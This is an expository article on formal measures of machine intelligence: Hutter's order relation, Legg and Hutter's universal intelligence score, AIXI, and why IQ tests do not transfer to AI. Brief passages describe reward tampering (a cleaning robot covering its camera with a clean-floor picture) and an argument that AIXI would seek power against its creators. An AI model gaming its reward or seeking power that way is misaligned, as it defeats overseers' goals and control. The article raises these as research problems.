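# Ordering agents by intelligence: how a single scale is built, and where present AI and humans fall on it

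## What it takes to put different agents on one scale

An intelligence order relation is a rule for deciding, given any two agents, whether one is at least as intelligent as the other. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a chess program or a thermostat. The best-known relation comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who developed it in the early 2000s as part of a mathematical theory of ideal agents. His doctoral student Shane Legg turned it into a score, which *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes as a different way of characterising Hutter's ordering.

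Neither a chess match nor a written exam could place all four of these agents on one scale: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; a current language model; an ordinary adult; and a machine that nobody has built yet. Deep Blue would win at chess, but it could not answer any of the questions on a written exam, which suits the adult and the language model. The unbuilt machine can't take either test, and we have only a description of how it would respond.

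The usual way to compare language models alone is to choose some tests and average the results. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The index is useful for choosing between two models, but the firm picked the weights, and in the same release it dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three more, so a one-point lead may partly reflect those choices. Weights can also be accidental. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A plain average therefore counts law almost six times as heavily, though nobody has argued that law is the better sign of intelligence.

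Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a definition instead of a list of tests. They reviewed ten definitions by psychologists and found that all of them describe much the same thing, an individual who succeeds at something in partly unknown surroundings and has to learn along the way. They summarize this as "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Reasoning, memory and planning count only insofar as they help the agent achieve its goals, so the definition can apply to a machine that has nothing like a brain. The "wide range" is important because it distinguishes Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, from Deep Blue, which would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

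One objection is that this measures success, which may be luck. Legg and Hutter give an example. A man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", paying the player for every yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, and the man shoots him, as he had planned from the start. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter answer the objection by averaging over many environments, so that good guesses succeed overall even if they sometimes end badly. They leave out intelligence that pursues no goal, because it would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

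### The loop of action, observation and reward

A tester has to convey the goal to the agent being tested. Language works for people, but poorly for dogs and not at all for Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter therefore borrow the method of animal trainers and of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's aim is always to collect as much reward as possible, so the tester can set a different task by changing what earns reward.

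Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the whole history. Neither definition depends on internal workings, so a person pressing keys and a machine that exists only on paper both count as agents.

Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and wins a reward if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best plan is to always guess 1. If the coins are biased, that plan can be poor, and a good player would notice the bias.

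How to total the rewards is less obvious than it looks. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at round 640. Which is better depends on how much the future counts, and the textbook remedy, shrinking each later reward by a fixed factor, only hides that choice in the factor: at 0.95 per round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter put the condition on the environment instead, and admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's value in an environment is then its expected total reward:

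V = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The coin game meets the condition if a correct guess earns ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. An agent's value then follows from how often it guesses right. Here are three simple agents in two versions of the game. The second agent can copy from the start because the environment shows one toss before the first guess.

| Agent | Value with fair coins | Value if each coin lands heads 90% of the time |
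|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Repeats the last result | 0.375 | 0.689 |
| Guesses at random | 0.333 | 0.333 |

### Partial and total orders

The agent that repeats the last result does better than the random one in both games, so any sensible rule should rank it higher. Compared with the first agent, it does worse with fair coins and better with biased ones. A rule that ranks one agent above another only if that agent does at least as well in every game leaves this pair undecided. Mathematicians call a ranking a partial order if it may leave some pairs undecided, and a total order if it settles every pair. In both, if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C. Head-to-head contests can violate this requirement, since chess program A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

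The "at least as well everywhere" rule is hard to argue with but nearly useless. Deep Blue beats almost everyone at chess, so the rule can't rank an ordinary adult above it, no matter how badly Deep Blue does at everything else.

Giving each agent a single number solves this problem, because any two numbers can be ranked or are tied. But combining an agent's scores into one number requires choosing a weight for each game. If the two coin games count equally, the agent that repeats the last result scores 0.53 and the one that always guesses one head scores 0.34. If fair coins carry 90% of the weight, the scores become 0.41 and 0.47. The order flips when fair coins carry about 80%. The random agent stays below the agent that repeats the last result whatever the weights are. The weights affect the order only for pairs that the partial order left unranked, but those include nearly all the pairs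 anyone wants to compare.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Ranking agents shows which is ahead but not by how much. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), classifies scales by how much their numbers show beyond order, and its terms are still in use. An ordinal scale gives only rank. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have finished a tenth of a second behind the winner or ten minutes behind. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 30 is twice the step from 10 to 20. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as much as 10 kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

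Which agent has the higher average test score can depend on how the scores are reported. Suppose agent A scores 0 and 9 on two tests, and agent B scores 4 on both. A has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. If the testers instead report the square root of every score, each test still ranks the two agents as before, but A's mean is now 1.5 and B's is 2. If the scores carry only rank, there is no reason to prefer one average over the other.

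Stevens granted that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results, and he thought of intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, since people differ little from one another compared with how far they all are from zero. That reasoning is fair when only people take the test, but it fails when the scale must also include thermostats and Deep Blue. Expected reward works better here because it has a natural zero (no reward) and its steps are equal by definition. But they are equal steps of reward, so twice the reward does not necessarily mean twice the intelligence.

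### Why an IQ score does not extend to machines

IQ is the obvious existing scale. It began as the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age and now fit people's results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 120 reaches an IQ of 136. About one in eight billion reaches 195, and above that there are no more people to compare with.

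AI models now get IQ scores too. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (July 2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reported that GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on unpublished questions from the testing site Tracking AI, the first model to pass 130 on that test. Scores depend a good deal on the questions, however. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* cites a Mensa-based Tracking AI ranking on which the older GPT 5.4 Pro reached 145. Such gaps may arise partly because models have memorised some questions, which is why Tracking AI keeps its second set unpublished.

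Keeping test questions secret does not settle what the score means. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe a program of about 960 lines that a third-year undergraduate wrote in a quarter of a semester. It could continue number series such as 7, 10, 13, 16 and fill gaps in words using a list of 25,143 words. For every other type of question, the researchers credited it with the score of a random guess. It still beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, including tests it had not seen before, yet nobody would call it as intelligent as an average person. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) identifies the assumption that fails, which is that the test taker is not just a collection of special-purpose routines for answering common IQ questions. A short test can stand in for a long one in people because skill at number series goes with skill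 at many other tasks, but a program's skill at number series need not come with any other ability.

Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. For scores to be comparable, they require measurement invariance, which means that test takers with the same amount of the underlying trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Unless someone checks that this holds across people and language models, a score of 136 need not mean the same thing for both. A current language model is plainly very different from a 960-line script, and its high score may well come with many other abilities. Researchers would have to test models to find out, because the human norms are no evidence for it.

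Norming the test on machines instead would require an average machine, an idea Dowe and Hernández-Orallo find ridiculous because there is no natural population of machines to average over. The difficulty of a question also becomes unclear. For people, a hard question is one that few get right, but anyone can write a program that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. Legg and Hutter add that the population would keep changing, so an unchanged machine could score 100 one year and 80 the next. They conclude that machines need an absolute measure, one that gives an agent the same score whatever other agents exist.

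### Describing environments by programs

An absolute measure still needs weights, but they can no longer come from a population or a committee's preferences. Legg and Hutter take them from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. A test taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. The examiner marks 58 wrong only because its rule is more complicated.

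To make "more complicated" precise, we can treat a program as a description of its output. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of digits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A thousand zeros have low complexity because the program needs only a loop, a print instruction and the number 1,000, which takes ten bits to write. For most records of a thousand coin flips, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand can have such a program.

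No program can compute K for every string, so in practice we find a short program and can rarely be sure that no shorter one exists. K also depends on the reference machine. For example, a machine with a particular record of coin flips built in could print that record on a very short command. Switching from one universal machine to another can raise K by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every string, because a translator program lets the new machine run the old one's programs. But that number may be large, and it can affect how agents rank.

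Environments can also be described by programs. The program for the coin game has to compute the chances of each result, not predict the tosses, so a game of pure luck can be very simple. Chess takes a longer program, and a realistic city a far longer one. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and they halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its values in all these environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight.

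## Writing down a measure that ranks every agent

Four years before Legg and Hutter published their score, Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) used the same kind of weights to compare agents directly. Hutter starts from an agent that does not know which environment it is in. Any program might be running the environment, so he gives every program such a weight. During play, programs drop out if they predict the wrong observations or rewards. The remaining programs, with their weights, form the universal mixture, written ξ. An agent's expected reward under the mixture is the weighted average of what it would earn from each remaining program.

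Hutter's intelligence order relation ranks agent π at least as high as agent π′ if π can expect at least as much future reward after every possible history h:

π ⪰ π′ if and only if V(π, ξ | h) ≥ V(π′, ξ | h) for every h

The tester has to choose a reference machine and a horizon, which is the number of future rounds to count. The definition has no other adjustable settings.

In a small example of the measure, only three programs exist. Each runs a two-round game in which the agent presses a red or blue button each round and receives a reward of ½ for the correct one. A 3-bit program rewards red in both rounds, a 4-bit program rewards blue in both, and a 5-bit program rewards red and then blue. Their weights are ⅛, 1/16 and 1/32, so the odds are 4 to 2 to 1. The table gives three agents' expected future reward. The agent in the last column presses red first, then repeats its press if it was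 rewarded and switches if it was not.

| History so far | Always red | Always blue | Red, then switch if unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Red, paid | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Red, unpaid | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blue, paid | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blue, unpaid | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The switching agent has the highest number in every row, or ties for it, so it ranks at least as high as the other two. The relation does not rank those two against each other, because always pressing red is better at the start, but always pressing blue is better after a red press that earns no reward. The blue agent would never reach that position by itself, because it never presses red. Hutter counts the position anyway, since he compares how agents would continue from any history, whoever produced it. For the same reason, a chess player with strong openings and weak endgames would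 be unranked against a player with the opposite strengths.

No agent can beat the switching agent in any row. The switching agent is a small-scale version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the full mixture. AIXI ranks at least as high as every other agent by construction, so its place at the top is no evidence that the order measures intelligence. Hutter wrote that he firmly believed it does, but he had no proof. Legg later pointed out that anyone who builds a ranking around AIXI still has to connect that ranking with what people mean by intelligence, which is why the later score starts from psychologists' definitions.

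### An order for agents with limited time

Nobody can compute the full mixture, so Hutter also defined a substitute. In every round, a program must output an action and its claimed reward, an estimate of how much reward it will collect from then on. One program is effectively at least as intelligent as another if its claimed reward is at least as high after every history.

Any program could overstate its expected reward, so Hutter considers only programs with a formal proof that they never report more than the true value under the mixture, though they may report less. The resulting order is partial, like the original. If the supposedly better program in a pair reports less than the other in some history, a computer searching through the histories will eventually find that history and refute the ranking. No finite search can confirm a ranking, because such a history could always be among those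 not yet checked.

Hutter then describes a computable agent, AIXI*tl*, that ranks at least as high in this order as every program within chosen limits on length, running time per round and proof length. It writes out every string up to the proof limit and keeps those that are valid proofs about some program. It discards the programs that are too long, and in each round it runs the rest for the permitted time and takes the action of the program that reports the highest expected reward. There may be about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and at a billionth of a second each, a single move would take about 40 trillion years.

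The bigger problem for ranking agents is that this order measures how well a program can justify its actions. A program that plays superbly ranks at the bottom if its estimate of its own reward is always zero. Neither Deep Blue nor any person has a proof about their expected reward across all programs. Hutter doubted that a sophisticated agent could find good actions without somehow justifying them, but he accepted that this justification might not yield a usable estimate of reward.

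### Which environments count and what they may pay

Legg and Hutter's score uses only the reward an agent can expect from the start, which is the first row of the table. It needs no claims or proofs, and it does not compare agents after every history. Each agent gets a single number, so the ranking is total. To define the score, Legg and Hutter had to decide which environments to include, how much reward each may give and how much weight each gets.

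Legg and Hutter include only environments in which a computer can calculate the probabilities of observations and rewards. There are far more possible rules for assigning these probabilities than there are programs, so most of the rules have no finite description. No tester could run those rules on a computer, and an agent would find little structure in them to learn.

The real universe might not be computable, which would leave it out of the sum. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, is incomputable. If physicists found such a law, computable approximations would still be accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that did well in computable environments would probably do well in the universe too.

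The measure limits total reward in each environment to 1 instead of applying a discount rate, so each environment can set its own schedule of rewards. The sum includes environments that give ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which favour agents that learn fast, as well as environments that give nothing until round 1,000, which favour patient agents.

Such a limit is natural in a game but odd in the real world. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the limit does not reflect reality and that the difference might be infinitely important. A commenter replies that without a limit one might have to compare infinities. This is a real difficulty, because an agent that earns 1 in every round forever and an agent that earns 0.1 would both have infinite totals.

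A deeper objection, which Legg and Hutter accept, is that rewards do not come from the universe at all. A person who touches something hot feels pain because of how people are made, so the reward arguably belongs inside the agent. But if agents controlled their own rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They treat this system as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

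That simplification hides a way to cheat. A tester may reward a cleaning robot whenever a camera shows a clean floor, and a capable robot could get more reward by covering the camera with a picture of a clean floor. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, another LessWrong post, lists this tendency, known as wireheading, among the measure's problems. It also points out that nothing in the environment can damage or alter the agent, whereas a falling anvil would stop a real robot's calculations.

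### Utility functions in place of rewards

*Universal agents and utility functions*, also on LessWrong, proposes as a remedy replacing the reward signal with a utility function that assigns a value to every possible future history. One commenter objects that defining such a function is the easy part, and that what people care about is the state of the outside world.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out the mathematics for a wide class of such functions. One motive is safety. They argue that whatever rewards its creators chose, AIXI would seek power to secure them, even at the creators' expense. They would prefer an agent whose goal a user can specify. They prove that a best agent still exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's value to any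 desired accuracy.

Some programs in the mixture stop producing output partway through, so the change also requires deciding what value to give an interrupted history. Using rewards had hidden this decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the game before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on. Always playing safe has a value of 1, and always taking the risk has a value of ⅔.

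Those values are calculated as if the end of the game were death, with no reward afterwards. The missing half of the probability could instead be a gap in the program's predictions. One standard correction is to ignore the gap and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which raises the risky agent's value to 2 and reverses the ranking. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such gaps correspond to a chance of death.

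A specifiable goal may well be an improvement for designing an agent, but it creates a new problem for ranking arbitrary agents. A reward signal informs every agent of the goal during play, whereas a utility function does not. If the goal is to press red every time, an agent that always presses red is optimal even if it understands nothing. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the degeneracy problem. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over many utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones. But the average is itself a utility function unless the tester tells the agent which function applies, and that requires some kind of signal, the simplest being reward.

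### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter instead give environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs and halves the weight of each, and the total stays finite because no valid program is the beginning of another.

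Weighting environments by difficulty, a natural alternative, would give a different measure because complexity and difficulty don't always match. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with intricate connections between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is very complex, yet an agent that does nothing does as well as any other. Conversely, a program that multiplies two large prime numbers and rewards the agent for finding the factors is short, but the task is extremely hard.

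They choose complexity because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which concerns what the environment is probably like, not how hard it is to succeed there. In the game with the twenty $10 notes, for example, a player after twelve rounds has to consider both a world in which "yes" always pays and one in which "yes" pays twelve times and then brings a bullet. The second world takes a longer program because it has to specify the number twelve and the change of rule, so it has less weight and saying yes is the better bet.

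Occam's razor can favor a bet against the simplest explanation because, as Legg notes, many slightly more complex hypotheses can together outweigh a simpler one. For example, three 11-bit programs that make the same prediction have one and a half times the weight of a single 10-bit program.

With the weights in place, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in environment μ. In the miniature example, always pressing red scores ⅛ × 1 + 1/16 × 0 + 1/32 × ½ = 0.141. Always pressing blue scores 0.078, and the switching agent scores 0.172. The order relation could not decide between red and blue, and the score puts red ahead.

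A difference of a few bits in description length can change which agent ranks higher. In the coin games, the agent that always guesses one head overtakes the agent that copies the last result when the fair-coin game has about 80% of the weight. This happens if the biased game's shortest description on the reference machine is just over two bits longer than the fair game's.

### Objections to Occam's razor

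The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but they reject the weights that favor simpler environments. They find the word "simplicity" vague and expect people, and perhaps superintelligent machines, to interpret it differently. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find both simple and complex things in nature, such as molecules and mammals. Machine learning researchers who have justified a preference for simple hypotheses have appealed to practical benefits, such as better predictions on new data, without assuming that the truth is simple.

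The charge of vagueness is the weaker part of this objection, since Kolmogorov complexity has an exact meaning once the reference machine is fixed. The demand for a foundation is harder to meet, though arithmetic helps a little. If the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than a thousand environments can have a weight above one thousandth, and fewer than a million can have a weight above one millionth. Sufficiently complex environments must therefore have tiny weights under any scheme. But this argument doesn't require the weight to halve with each additional bit of complexity, or a 20-bit environment to count for more than a 30-bit one.

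Weighting all environments equally would not work. Critics have cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because their weights are unequal. That answers the critics, but it also means that the measure needs unequal weights to rank agents.

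Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, which first eliminates any option that is dominated, meaning that some other option is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. It then accepts that there is no single best way to choose among the rest. For agents, the elimination step is the "at least as well everywhere" rule. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this rule eliminates no agent when applied across all computable environments.

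The proof starts with a rival that seems to dominate some agent. The two must act differently after some history. An environment can replay that history, then give maximum reward forever if the agent's action is chosen and no reward forever if the rival's is chosen. The agent beats the rival there. This environment is computable because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. Even an agent that does nothing outperforms its rivals in some environments like this.

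A ranking across all computable environments needs weights, and any weights will favour some agents. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests updating the weights with data from our own universe. This would make them easier to defend to someone who wants to know how an agent would do here, but the ranking would then measure success in our universe. Occam's razor gives definite and fairly natural weights, but Dominitz and Manski are right that nobody has shown them to be the true probabilities.

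### The highest and lowest scores

Since the score is a weighted sum, it equals the agent's expected reward in a single mixed environment. In this mixture, the agent is placed in an environment chosen at random, with simpler ones more likely, and isn't told which one it is in. The best agent keeps track of which environments remain possible and how much weight each has, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No machine can score higher than this agent, however powerful its hardware. The agent is Hutter's AIXI, except that Legg removes the discounting and restricts it to environments whose total reward is at most 1.

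The highest score is still less than 1. Hutter gives an example with two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, with full reward forever, or to hell, with none. The action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which one it is in, so no agent can do well in both. AIXI gets the best average over all environments, but it can still do very badly in some of them.

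The lowest-scoring agent is one that tries to collect as little reward as possible. Leike and Hutter, who use a version of the score with discounting and values between 0 and 1, call this agent AIXI's twin sister. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a reward maximiser into a minimiser, so getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. Some environments always give reward and others never do, so the highest possible score is below 1 and the lowest is above 0.

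In the miniature example, the worst agent presses blue first, switches after a rewarded press and repeats an unrewarded one. Its expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.79 for the best agent and 0.5 for one that presses at random. To do worse than random, an agent has to understand the game and use that understanding to lose. A very capable agent can therefore score very low if it pursues something other than the reward. The score measures success at the tester's goals, so it measures ability only for agents that are trying to achieve them.

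### Why nobody can compute the score

Calculating the score exactly would require knowing every environment's complexity K, which no program can compute. A tester would also have to add up infinitely many terms, many of them expected rewards over endless play. And as Wyeth and Hutter note, no algorithm can determine which programs give proper probabilities and which break off.

AIXI is incomputable too. There is an algorithm whose successive guesses eventually settle on AIXI's next action, but it is extremely slow, and nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats incomputability as the central problem, but suggests that agents' scores can in principle keep rising with more computing power and data, given the right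 algorithms.

Legg and Hutter defend an incomputable definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check every possible regularity, so statisticians test for a long list of them. If that list were the definition, someone could design a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed every test, and we would have to call it random. The undergraduate's 960-line program showed a similar weakness in IQ tests. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the strong definition and look for better tests of it. The defence is reasonable for a definition, but it does not help anyone find an actual agent's score. Researchers can still prove inequalities between simple agents or estimate scores from a sample of environments.

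### Judging agents by behaviour alone

The formula depends only on what an agent does, not on how it does it. The philosopher Ned Block criticized this way of judging intelligence in 1981 by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. The machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, yet it seems to have no intelligence.

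Legg and Hutter answer that an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, but it does not show that Block was wrong about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

A Blockhead can also score well on their own measure. Leike and Hutter point out that a long enough table of AIXI's first moves can come as close as we like to AIXI's score, because discounting makes later rewards count for very little. At a discount of 0.95 per round, 90 rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of that score. With ten possible observations in each round, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This finite table exists as a mathematical object, but there is no general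 procedure for filling it in, because AIXI is not computable.

Limiting the agent's resources can exclude such tables. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes a solution by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. It scores programs running on a machine that must produce an action at fixed intervals, and looks for the best program up to a given length. The table is far too long to qualify. However, a program's score then depends on the speed of the machine that runs it, so the same program could rank higher on a faster computer.

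Legg and Hutter treat understanding the same way as efficiency. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding Chinese would improve the answers in some environment, the score already includes the difference. If understanding would never change any answer, they do not see how to define it.

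## Ranking simple, specialised and general agents by hand

Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence, but it is sometimes possible to show that one agent scores higher than another. Agent A ranks above agent B if it gets more reward in most environments and its weighted losses elsewhere are smaller than its gains. In his 2008 thesis, Legg uses this kind of argument to order agents from one that acts at random up to AIXI. He describes each agent briefly and explains what it can exploit that a weaker one would miss. The arguments are mostly informal, and some are stronger than others.

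### Agents that learn little or nothing

The random agent gives every action the same probability. Legg ranks it lowest, leaving aside agents that try to fail. Its score is above zero, as every agent's must be. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that environments that always send the same observation and reward are highly probable on many reference machines. These environments give every agent the same reward, so they don't help to rank agents.

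Deep Blue can exploit the structure of chess, where random moves almost never win. Legg expects it to earn little anywhere else. Strictly, an agent needs a response to every possible history, and Legg does not say what Deep Blue would do if the observations were not chess positions. The choice could matter, because if it output 0 for every input it could not interpret, it would perfectly predict an endless sequence of zeros.

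Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, cancel this kind of luck by allowing negative rewards and pairing every environment with a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. On a suitable reference machine, the two have the same weight. An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, and its total score is 0. Deep Blue is such an agent, since it would keep winning at chess even if every win were punished. In this version of the measure, it ties with the random agent, and agents that seek out punishment can score below 0.

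Legg's next agent can learn to predict only two sequences, 0000… and 1111…. It is hopeless at chess and nearly everything else. He still ranks it above Deep Blue, because the programs that produce these sequences are very short and so have far more weight than chess. He admits this is counterintuitive.

The first agent that learns in a general way keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pairing of observation and action. When it sees a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. Suppose a lamp shows red or green and the environment rewards the agent for pressing the button of the same colour. The table learner soon presses the right button about 95% of the time, while the random agent stays at 50%. The same method works in any environment where the latest observation is enough to tell which action earns the most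 reward, so Legg ranks this agent above both the random agent and Deep Blue.

### Remembering more and looking further ahead

The table learner fails at a very simple game. In each round it chooses up or down, and in round k it earns 2^(−k) if its choice differs from the one before. The observation is always blank. An agent that alternates earns ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. But the table has only one entry for "up" and one for "down", so it cannot represent that the better choice is the opposite of the last one. If the learner settles on one action and departs from it only when it chooses at random, it earns about 0.05.

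Legg therefore extends the table to cover the last two actions, observations and rewards. The new agent can learn that up is rewarded after down and down is rewarded after up. Legg argues that it can adapt to every regularity the first learner could, and so should generally score higher.

However, the extra memory makes the agent slower to learn. With ten possible observations, two actions and two levels of reward, the table grows from 20 entries to 1,600, and the agent needs more experience to fill it. The score counts rewards from the first round, so slow learning lowers it. Legg and Hutter see this as a merit because the score then reflects how quickly an agent learns from data. Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that we normally give people time to learn before judging their intelligence.

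Both table learners consider only the next reward. Legg shows what they miss with the example of a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, which gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb, which gives no reward. From the top, it slides down in the next round whatever action it chooses, and sliding in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k).

An agent that always rests earns 1/32, then 1/64 and so on, which adds up to 1/16. An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding, starting with a climb, earns 1/4 in the first two rounds, 1/16 in the next two, 1/64 in the two after that and so on, for a total of 1/3. The table compares these two plans with less consistent behaviour.

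| Behaviour | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always rests | 0.063 |
| Rests, but takes one action in ten at random | 0.082 |
| Acts at random | 0.225 |
| Climbs and slides, but takes one action in ten at random | 0.324 |
| Always climbs and slides | 0.333 |

In round 1, an agent that looks only at the next reward compares a reward of 0 for climbing with 1/32 for resting, so it rests. Legg's look-ahead agent adds up the next two rewards and compares ¼ for climbing then sliding with 3/64 for resting twice, so it climbs.

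The look-ahead agent must first discover what happens at the top, which it can do through its random actions. But an agent that rests for the first ten rounds can earn only about 0.0003 after that, however well it plays. The example therefore shows the value of planning with known rules better than the value of learning them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that limiting the total reward causes this problem more widely. Environments that give most of their reward late generally need longer programs, which favours hasty agents.

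The lower part of the ranking is less certain than it looks. On the slide, random actions earn almost three times as much as mostly resting. In the up-and-down game, the random agent earns ¼, about five times as much as a learner that has settled on one action. The table learner can rank above the random agent only if it makes up for such losses in other environments. Legg says it does better in almost all environments, which is plausible, but he does not prove it.

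If the slide is taller and takes two rounds to climb, an agent that looks only two rounds ahead sees two rewards of zero from climbing, so it prefers to rest. It earns about 1/16, although repeatedly climbing twice and then sliding would earn 1/7. An agent that looks three rounds ahead would solve this but would fail on a still taller slide.

AIXI has no such fixed limit. It uses the whole history instead of the last two rounds, considers every computable pattern, and looks as far ahead as there is reward to collect. It also explores deliberately, trying an unfamiliar action when the information is likely to be worth more than the reward it gives up, whereas the table learners try such actions only by chance. Legg proves that a similar agent, designed for environments where only the latest observation matters and every mistake can be undone, eventually acts optimally in all of them, though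 he does not establish how long this takes.

Legg places no particular program in the wide gap between the look-ahead agent and AIXI. He writes that for more complex agents it is usually hard to tell which scores higher. Two modern programs would each do better in some environments, and nobody could add up the differences. Ranking by hand works well mainly when one agent extends another.

### A toy ranking with four environments

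A small example with invented scores shows how the weights affect a specialist. It has four environments, with complexities of 2, 4, 6 and 20 bits, and the 20-bit one is chess. The general agent is mediocre at the first three and poor at chess. The specialist plays chess perfectly and does badly at the other three.

| Environment | Weight | General agent's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
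| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 bits | 0.0156 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 bits (chess) | 0.00000095 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.188** | **0.033** |

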